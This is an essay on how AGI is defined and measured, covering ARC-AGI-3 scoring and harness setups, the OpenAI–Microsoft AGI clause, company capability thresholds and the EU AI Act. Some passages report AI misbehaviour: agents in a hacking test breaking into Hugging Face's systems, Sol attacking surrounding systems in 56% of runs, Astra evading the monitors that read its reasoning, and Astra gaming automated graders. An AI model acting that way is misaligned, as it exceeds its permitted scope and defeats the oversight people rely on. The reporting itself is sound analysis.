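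Whether skill or learning efficiency matters more for safety depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a virus is equally dangerous whether or not it learned virology efficiently. Learning efficiency matters more when a system faces something its developers never tested, such as an unfamiliar security system, because a system with only memorised skills would probably fail there. Capability tests on known tasks provide little evidence of how a system would perform in such unfamiliar situations.

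### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, usually with a score that lets people compare systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms for categories such as small things and things to see in the sky, then comes to a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

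Raji and colleagues mainly criticised the use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers had come to treat success on these benchmarks as progress in vision or language understanding in general. But people chose which objects and language tasks to include, often because the data were easy to get. A score measures performance on that collection, and there is no neutral way to choose a finite sample of "everything". Raji and colleagues recommended using benchmarks for the specific tasks they contain and examining systems in other ways too, such as by studying their errors.

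One answer is that a test can measure something useful without covering everything. A driving test doesn't include every road, yet people who pass it are safer drivers than people who fail. That answer depends on evidence that success on the test predicts success elsewhere. There is usually plenty of such evidence for people, but researchers have to collect it again for a machine trained in an unusual way.

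Chollet's own tests had a version of this problem. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver must work out from a few examples how one small coloured grid turns into another. Their designers kept the official problems private so that no developer could train on them. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation found that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but nobody had told the model about it. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI data, either by accident or on purpose.

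### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To avoid an arbitrary list of tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues based their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They picked ten abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the kinds of question that psychologists use with people. A system that matched the well-educated adult on all ten would score 100%.

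| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

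The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, because it could not reliably retain what it learned in one conversation for the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired, much like a person with amnesia, if the missing 10% were memory. They also describe how developers hide such gaps. For example, a model that can't store memories may manage for a while if it can reread a very long record of what has happened so far.

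The result depends on the choice to weight the ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would look far closer to a well-educated adult if mathematics counted for half, and far further away if long-term memory did. The objection that Raji and colleagues raised is more fundamental. The ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores, and a test of one human skill can stand in for tests of others because those skills are correlated in people. Nobody has shown that they are correlated in language models, and GPT-5's scores, which range from full marks to zero, suggest that they often aren't.

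These results are for models that OpenAI and others had replaced by late 2026, so they are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and tests learning more directly. It consists of short computer games that no player has seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts using up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so the player has to experiment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

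The score depends on how many actions a system takes, compared with people who also saw the game for the first time. For each level that the system completes,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. There is a cap slightly above the human standard. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and a system that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

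In a hypothetical example with five levels, one system completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck, which gives it a score of 6/15, or 40%. Another completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and scores 25%. The first system scores higher because the test measures how efficiently a system learns and counts completion only as part of that. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence. Someone who cared only about completion would rank the two systems in the opposite order.

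The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game solved it completely. The designers kept only games that met this standard, and more than two people solved many of them. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

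At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading AI models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another.

### Why one model can have two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. It found two causes in the official harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

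OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material so that less of it is lost. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that it uses the same setup for everyone to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. By September, ARC Prize had begun to publish both kinds of result.

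| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups measure different things. The standard one compares models when each gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. The adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The choice of setup can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but the order is reversed in ARC Prize's *Results*, which list the higher figures.

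Journalists and commentators often overlooked the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort turned off, 34 points higher than its score in the standard setup at maximum effort.

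The headline of that article is still an overstatement, because the result required both the better model and the better memory. With the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games than the ones where Astra reached 99.9%.

The adapted setup also differs from a harness built for particular games. ARC-AGI-3's designers had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. People had supplied much of the strategy in that harness, and it didn't transfer to the other game. The adapted setup contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI's customers use the same memory features for ordinary work. So a score near 100% on dozens of hidden games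 is good evidence that the model and its memory features together can learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people.

The adapted score is usually more relevant to safety, because people deploy systems with whatever software makes them most useful. A developer who relied on a test that kept wiping a model's memory to argue that the model was incapable of something dangerous could be badly wrong about the finished product. The standard score is more useful for buyers or researchers who want to compare models.

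ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved the games, but it reports that this was mistaken. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which controls moved them. The idea that language models can't learn efficiently from new experience has therefore lost much of its support, at least for closed games with fixed rules. ARC Prize points out that the real world is messier and more open-ended. It was already planning ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

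### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Near the top, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, along with results in mathematics and computer security. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on that moment as the start of a new period, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). He was more direct in an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.

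Neither of them named a definition or a test that Astra had passed. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the research conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared the claim with the evidence. The paper found that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so it collected the ones that researchers had proposed. They include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the robot student test, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Levels of AGI.

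Astra had impressive results on several of the tests and no results on others. Its scores ranged from 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The comparison's only evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. ARC Prize, whose test had produced the most famous score, wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

AGI Society pointed out another gap in the evidence. Within days of the claims, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. When a company demonstrates abilities across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. Nilsson's employment test would have counted the two models together because it scores machines as a group, but a claim that Astra in particular is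 general can't rely on the other model's abilities.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra's success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive". He said it was not proof of AGI, despite the test's name, and expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accused people who drew sweeping conclusions from particular feats of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole.

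Whether Astra counts as AGI depends mostly on the definition. If breadth is enough, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold, AGI had arrived years earlier. Under OpenAI's own charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Bauschard found no public evidence that Astra did. Hassabis wants a system to be consistent as well as broad, not brilliant at some tasks and strangely helpless at others. He has also suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 could come up with general relativity. Goertzel, who had helped choose the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra let him work faster but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

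The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was still uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to grasp what a user wanted. It seemed very good at producing what an automated grader would rate highly, even when that wasn't what the person had in mind. If this is right, the model's gaps were not reassuring, because a system that is excellent at reaching goals but poor at understanding which goals people intend is close to what Amodei and colleagues worried about in 2016. Such a system doesn't have to be AGI by anyone's definition to cause trouble.

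By 2026 OpenAI no longer had a contract with Microsoft that depended on whether it had built AGI, so Brockman's remarks had no direct legal effect. Bauschard reports that Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or even a spiritual concept. The statement that an "era" had begun is very hard to test, because no failure by a model would clearly refute it.

### A destination seen from close up

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a driver's destination to explain this kind of muddle. In his analogy, the name is enough for the driver to choose a direction from far away, but too imprecise to settle exactly where to stop once the driver gets close.

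An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, develops the same idea using the example of a holiday in New York. While the travellers are far away, it hardly matters whether "New York" means the state or the city, and any nearby airport will do. As they get closer, they have to choose between Brooklyn and Broadway, then a theatre, a show and seats. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" no longer helps them decide where to go.

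In the early 2000s, people used "artificial general intelligence" to urge researchers to stop building only specialised programs. Gubrud's definition required human-level ability and Goertzel and Pennachin's did not, but this difference did not matter for that purpose. It began to matter once there were systems that met one definition and not the other.

The post goes further and argues, less convincingly, that the disagreement is a sign that AGI is close. People also disagreed about the meaning of AGI in 2005, when no system met any of the definitions. A vague term can also cause disputes however close or far AGI is, if the term never referred to a single thing, which is roughly what LeCun and Raji and colleagues believe. The test results are much better evidence of how far AI has come than the disagreement over what to call it.

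The vagueness of the term "AGI" does little harm to researchers who only need a direction, but anyone who applies a rule about AGI has to judge systems that are close to it, and the definitions disagree most about those systems.

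## 2018 to 2026: AGI in company contracts and safety policies

For nearly seven years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft included a rule that made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the test for AGI, then changed who would apply it, and finally dropped the test. In the meantime, AI companies wrote safety policies that take effect when a model has particular dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, whether or not it counts as AGI.

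### The charter definition

In its charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires a high degree of autonomy but not a mind. It sets the required level of performance as better than humans, and the required breadth as most of the tasks that have economic value.

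This wording is clear enough for a mission statement, but a test would have to be more precise. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. It is also unclear whether a system would qualify if it outperformed the average worker but not the best ones, or outperformed everyone at a hundred times the cost. "Systems" is plural, so a large set of specialised programs might qualify together, as they could in Nilsson's employment test.

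In 2019, OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever gave almost the same definition in *The OpenAI Mission*, but wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". Payroll software is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous, so a change that hardly matters in a blog post could decide a lawsuit.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI didn't specify who would estimate that chance. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival would have little basis for holding the company to its promise.

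### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the definition through OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" includes no measure of its own, so a technology is pre-AGI until someone decides that AGI has arrived. According to Willison, Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights.

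The arrangement fitted the charter, which committed OpenAI to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. An investor could profit from the early products without controlling a machine that could do most people's jobs.

The clause depended on a declaration that AGI existed, which only OpenAI's board could make, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but might lose access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI independently. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that its own product met a vague definition.

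### The $100 billion test

A later agreement reportedly made the definition more precise. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about a 2023 contract that the companies hadn't disclosed. Under that contract, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

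This test measures profit, which can vary independently of breadth, level and autonomy. A program that only chose which advertisements to show would be narrow by any definition, but it could pass if it was profitable enough. A system that outperformed people at every job could fail if competitors sold equally good ones and drove prices down to cost.

The test makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of AGI. It protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them in full, and profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which requires a forecast, and it doesn't specify a period. A business that earns $5 billion a year would need 20 years to reach the total, and the parties could disagree about whether it had the ability from the start or only after those 20 years.

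Accounts of the contract also differ. According to Ticong, Microsoft risked losing access if the board declared AGI *or* the technology reached a set level of profitability. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, the technology couldn't count as AGI without the profits. If The Information was right, the board had much less freedom to declare AGI than Ticong suggests.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

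Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't define AGI or explain how the two companies would choose the panel. According to a joint statement from February 2026 that Willison quotes, the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

The panel reduced the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the panelists would still have needed a standard for AGI, and experts with views as different as Agüera y Arcas's and Marcus's would probably have reached different conclusions.

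The companies also made less depend on that verdict, and six months later they removed most of what was left.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its Azure cloud service | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
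| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies could measure.

In the April announcement, Microsoft (2026) described OpenAI's remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". They now depend on a date and an amount of money. Willison took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

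OpenAI and Microsoft hadn't reached agreement about AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that they reopened their contract because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing terms. Both companies wanted more predictability, and a fixed date is more predictable than a panel's decision.

Less than five months later, Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era". If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October terms, a panel would have had to settle the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, and its decision would have determined whether the payments stopped.

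### Thresholds in safety policies

Companies' safety policies focus instead on which model capabilities would require more protection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop this approach in 2023, explains that setting capability thresholds in advance should push developers to work urgently on the protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create a new kind of danger. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons,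 another for misaligned systems in sensitive positions, and another for automated research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

The table gives one threshold from each company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
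|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Threshold | Critical cybersecurity | Automated research and development | Harmful manipulation |
| Ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm |
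| Evidence | Capability tests and expert judgement | A comparison with the company's own researchers, or a measured doubling in the rate of AI progress | Early-warning tests and a broader risk assessment |
| What must follow | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | Stronger security, records of all critical development work, alignment checks and published risk reports | A detailed review of the safety case before public release |
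| Is AGI a trigger? | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention AGI in these documents, but only as the goal of their work. Any duty to stop or add protection depends on something other than whether a system counts as AGI.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest of the three to a definition of AGI. Like OpenAI's charter, it compares machines with workers, but it specifies which workers (Anthropic's own researchers and engineers) and limits the machines' cost to about five times theirs. It covers only one kind of work, so a system could meet it without being good at law or nursing. That work matters because of the feedback Chalmers described, in which AI systems get better at designing AI systems.

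Anthropic can also declare the threshold crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause. "Twice as fast" means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might produce much less than that, since progress also depends on other things.

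In July 2026 Anthropic revised this test to address the possibility that AI tools could greatly speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of new ideas, slowed it down by the same amount, so that progress looked normal. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule that names a specific ability is easier to apply than one about AGI, but some abilities are still hard to measure.

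The thresholds at least let a company assess each danger separately, while a single verdict on whether a model is AGI would hide the differences between them. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, because the model remained well below the level of the company's researchers and engineers.

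The three policies also differ in how firmly they bind the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more conditional policy, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but under the new policy a model can cross a threshold without Anthropic having to pause.

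### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first put its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to real use in 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the unreleased model Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

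OpenAI was already responding to a separate incident, in which agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

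By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models must exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

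The perfect score is the weakest evidence here because OpenAI itself suspected the benchmark was contaminated. The expert assessments are much closer to the ability the threshold describes, but they covered only a few systems and the threshold refers to "many", so OpenAI still had to use judgement.

OpenAI released the model on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first at the Critical level. Before the release, the rating had led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, strengthen its protections and restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

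But OpenAI itself decided both that Astra had crossed the line and that the new safeguards were good enough, just as its board once had the sole power to declare AGI. The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so other filters have to catch the rest. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its private reasoning, and when instructed to, it could sometimes evade the monitors that read this reasoning.

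None of this depended on whether Astra was AGI, which people were still arguing about. The Critical threshold includes breadth, level and autonomy, but only within one field. The model has to attack many kinds of system, succeed against good defences and work without help. A program that could do nothing else would get the same rating. Someone who agrees with Marcus that Astra isn't AGI can therefore still accept the rating, and Astra's poor result on AutomationBench wouldn't make a hospital any safer if Astra could break into its network.

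### The case for separate thresholds

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe dangers in terms of what AI could do and who might use it. They worry that terrorists could use AI as a skilled hacker or virologist, that states will race for military dominance, and that an autonomous system could escape human control. Each danger calls for a different response. To keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, they propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting models from theft and training them to refuse harmful requests. To discourage a rival state from seeking dominance, they propose threatening sabotage.

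This supports separate thresholds because a trigger is most useful when it indicates what to do. If tests show that a model has a virologist's skills, its developer knows which requests to block and which experts to call, which it wouldn't know from a finding that the model is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues still use a general category, superintelligence, for the most extreme danger, because they think the only state controlling such a system could overwhelm all the others in many ways at once.

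The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticise the idea of an AGI trigger more directly in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no particular reason to act differently. They expect AI's effects to come gradually, as people find uses for a system and reorganise their work around it, whereas everybody can see that something has changed when a country tests a nuclear bomb.

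Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it is in a position to affect. This is a problem for capability thresholds as well as for AGI, because the same model is more dangerous when it manages a company's servers than when it runs on a computer with no connections. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems takes both into account. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without making the model more capable.

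### Combined abilities and dangers missing from the list

A list of separate thresholds can miss a danger that comes from several abilities combined. A model might score just below the threshold for hacking but be able to work alone for days and be good at deceiving people. It could trick an employee into revealing a password and so avoid the hardest part of the attack. Testers who checked only its technical hacking skill would underestimate what it could do.

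OpenAI's framework recognises one such combination. A model with High hacking ability that could also carry out long plans by itself might get around the software that restricts and monitors it, which would make every other risk harder to control. However, the framework treats long-range autonomy as a "research category", which has no thresholds of its own. OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in one of the three main areas.

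The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can do harm without being rated Critical. OpenAI had rated only Astra Critical, so the agents responsible were either rated lower or not rated. They did harm because they could hack and had enough autonomy to attack a target outside their test. Eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with more attention to alignment and monitoring throughout training.

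*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, identifies a related gap. One way to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity is to automate attacks from start to finish, but a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could do that. The critique also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. Astra met that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

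OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions: it could plausibly cause harm, testers can measure it, the harm would be severe, AI makes something possible that wasn't before, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. These conditions keep the list of tracked dangers short enough to be useful, but they exclude slow harms that people could in principle reverse and any danger nobody yet knows how to measure.

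Each company decides which dangerous capabilities to list, and companies have differed on persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that society couldn't be expected to cope by itself with the extreme persuasion described in the framework's first version, and that a company should track such a danger long before it arrives. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

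In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, as a major category of risk. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track manipulation, but OpenAI (2026) says that framework remains the foundation of its approach.

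Hendrycks and colleagues also provide support for this objection. They expect that some of the weapons AI makes possible will be "unknown unknowns", which nobody could put on a list in advance, and they think the challenges are too broad for piecemeal measures.

An AGI trigger would fill these gaps poorly. It would cover unlisted fields, but only once a system could do most things well, and a system may gain a dangerous ability long before that.

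A better option is to add broader checks to the specific ones. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. It began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research also gives some protection against unlisted dangers, because a model that sped up AI progress could quickly bring on all the listed threats "and more". Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 to find less extreme risks sooner, which could help reveal a model with several moderately dangerous abilities.

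Anthropic must also publish a new risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The comparison is with earlier models, so this trigger requires neither a definition of AGI nor a new threshold. But the comparison covers only models that Anthropic has analysed for weapons, misalignment or automated research, so a danger outside those areas could still go unexamined.

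## 2021 to 2026: how laws define general-purpose AI and set thresholds

A company can interpret or rewrite its own safety policy, but lawmakers need firmer definitions because thousands of developers have to work out whether a law applies to them, and courts may have to settle disagreements. In the 2020s, legislators and officials in Europe and the United States looked for a description of broad AI models that an outsider could check. They mostly settled on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and did not make any company's duties depend on whether it had built AGI.

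### The 2021 draft

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how risky their uses are, and the final law keeps that scheme. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law bans social scoring, and its high-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. European legislators did not treat narrow systems as harmless. A program that only sorts job applications is about as narrow as a chess program, yet it faces some of the strictest rules in the Act.

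The draft classified a system by its "intended purpose", the use that its provider had in mind. This works for a system built to mark exams. But a language model's provider may have no particular use in mind, and the same model can sort job applications and write poems. If officials relied on the provider's description, a general assistant would fall outside the high-risk rules even when an employer used it to choose staff. If they considered everything the model could do, almost every language model would be high-risk. Such a model also fitted neither category in the EU expert group's 2019 division of AI into narrow and general.

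The two bodies that had to approve the law proposed different fixes. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, added "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that their providers intend to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition or translation. A program that could only transcribe speech might qualify under that wording, because the Council was counting the settings where people could use a system rather than the tasks it could do, and doctors, journalists and courts can all use transcription. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 borrowed the Stanford term "foundation model" and required broad training data and adaptability to many tasks.

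The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter for "general-purpose AI models". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as combining two kinds of regulation, one for AI systems based on their risks and one for general-purpose models based on their capabilities. Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, calls for a clear separation between systems and models so that companies know which rules apply to them.

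### The final definition

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

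Most of this definition is about breadth. "Competently" adds a minimum level of performance, but the definition doesn't compare models with people, so a model could qualify while doing every task worse than a trained adult. Nor does it require autonomy or a mind. The provider's purpose, which was decisive in the 2021 draft, no longer matters, so the language model inside a shop's delivery assistant is still general-purpose and its developer still has duties.

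Those duties are fairly light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document how they made the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can skip some of the paperwork.

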